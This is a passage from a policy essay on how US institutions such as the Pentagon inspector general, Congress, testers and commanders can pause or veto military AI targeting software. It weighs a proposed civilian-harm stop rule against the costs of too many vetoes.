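The Pentagon's inspector general can obtain documents, interview officials and publish findings, but can't order anyone to act on them. The defence secretary can block some investigations of sensitive operations, although Congress must then receive an explanation. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

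Published findings can still give lawmakers evidence to challenge an administration. On 13 May 2026 the inspector general's office issued an evaluation of the civilian harm programme. Two Democratic lawmakers, Crow and Warren, wrote to Hegseth that its findings showed the administration had defunded and impeded the protection of civilians, "potentially in violation of federal law". That is their interpretation, but they would have had much less to base it on without the evaluation. The evaluation came two and a half months after the Minab strike, so it could only help to prevent later strikes of that kind.

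### Congress

Unlike testers and inspectors, Congress can change the law or withhold money. The Brennan Center believes Congress has done very little of either on military AI.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which has no power to write laws, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups and research institutions. Oliverio reported that they told members human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. No serving official was on the witness list to explain how long officers had to review a target in Iran. An armed services committee could ask a commander that question and use the answer when it writes the next defence bill.

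Binding rules are most likely to appear in the annual defence bill. Before senators drafted their version in 2026, several introduced separate bills on military AI. Adam Schiff wanted a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its limit on autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person. Mark Kelly wanted the military to keep records of targeting decisions.

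The Senate committee's defence bill combines many of these ideas. Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it covers AI used in targeting as well as the weapons themselves. Commanders and operators would have to hold "ultimate human responsibility", defined partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force. Officials would have to review a system before development and again before fielding, and lawyers would have to update their review. Training would cover how to question and override the software. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and it drops Slotkin's waiver.

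The House would instead have the Pentagon write most of the rules. One section would require it to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." The update would bring Adler's software under the directive. But unless Congress specified more, the officials who want to use the software would also decide what the new rules require.

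Even the Senate's version might not change much for Brandt. His superiors could argue that he is able to intervene because his screen has a reject button. Just Security observes that the senators' bills don't establish how much time, information or independence an operator needs, or address the pace of a campaign. None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of the likely harm to civilians before a system goes into use.

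By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Leaders of both chambers then negotiate a single text and can drop any section. The bill was not yet law in early December, so none of these provisions were binding.

### A compulsory pause after grave harm

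Hudson wants Congress to add what he calls a civilian stop rule. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary halt to the system's use in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when there are doubts about its reliability or legality.

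The law of war already requires an attacker to call off a strike once it becomes clear that the target isn't military. But that duty covers only the attack in question, while a stop rule would also protect other schools wrongly listed as targets in the same database.

How much of a campaign a suspension would stop depends on what counts as a "comparable mission". Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so suspending it entirely would have halted most of the campaign. A narrower pause after the Minab strike could have covered only planned attacks on buildings whose records nobody had recently checked. Commanders could have kept striking missile launchers, and analysts could have started checking the old records the same day.

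An enemy could try to trigger a pause with a false report, and commanders who feared a pause might be slower to admit a mistake. Under the rule, someone outside the command would therefore need to judge evidence from both American and foreign sources quickly. This seems feasible, since the first American assessment of the Minab strike reportedly took no more than a week. The pause should also end on a fixed date unless the review finds a fault, so that a headquarters doesn't lose a useful tool because investigators are slow.

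### Whose refusal is binding

A person's power to refuse depends on the legal force of their decision and on how safe they are from the people they refuse. For the American offices and their suppliers, the position is roughly this:

| Who | What they can do | Does a refusal bind? | Who can weaken or remove the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition decision authority | Keep software out of the execution phase | Yes | Pentagon leaders |
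| Commander | Reject a target or pause a tool | Yes | A superior |
| Military lawyer | Find a weapon or an attack unlawful | Usually advice | Pentagon leaders, within the law |
| Civilian harm staff | Warn and suggest changes | No | The defence secretary, though only Congress can abolish the centre |
| Operational test director | Report that a weapon doesn't work | No, but can delay production | The defence secretary can cut staff |
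| Inspector general | Investigate and publish | No | The president |
| Supplier | Withhold its own model | Only until the buyer finds another | The buyer |
| Court | Rule government action unlawful | Yes, in cases it can hear | A higher court, or Congress by changing the law |
| Congress | Ban a use or withhold money | Yes | A presidential veto, unless two-thirds of each chamber override it |

Most of the people who could immediately stop a tool work for the department that wants to use it. Courts and Congress are more independent but slow, and an American court is unlikely to review a target list during a war. Testers, inspectors and civilian harm staff are most likely to notice a fault early, but they usually have to persuade someone else to act on it.

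A modest change would let one of these advisers briefly pause the process. For example, a law could allow the test director to block a new version of targeting software for seven days. After that, only the defence secretary could approve it, in writing and with a copy to Congress. The secretary would keep the final decision but couldn't later claim not to have known about the fault.

### The danger of too many vetoes

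Each extra veto also creates another way to block a good system. Suppose six offices must approve an update that helps software recognise a new rocket launcher, and each refuses one good update in 20. If their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 26 per cent of good updates. If each office takes five days and they review the update in turn, an approved update takes a month to arrive, and in that time soldiers and civilians may die from rockets fired by launchers that the old version failed to recognise.

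Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but warned against needless constraints. He thinks the difficulty will be loosening the rules quickly enough as the technology improves. Deptula, the planner of the 1991 air campaign, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, because the pace and scale would be so different. The 2022 action plan maintains that it could also work in a large war, but nobody has tested that in practice.

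Giving more people a veto can also make each of them less careful. A lawyer may approve a tool assuming that the testers checked its error rate, while the testers approve it assuming that the lawyer will restrict its use to farmland. Six approvals based on such assumptions may provide less protection than two from people who know that nobody else will check.

These are good reasons to have few vetoes and to put them early. Offices can review an update at the same time, which would cut the review from a month to five days, and most can advise without a veto. Like the objection to slower approval, this one is much stronger for missile defence than for a planned strike on a building.
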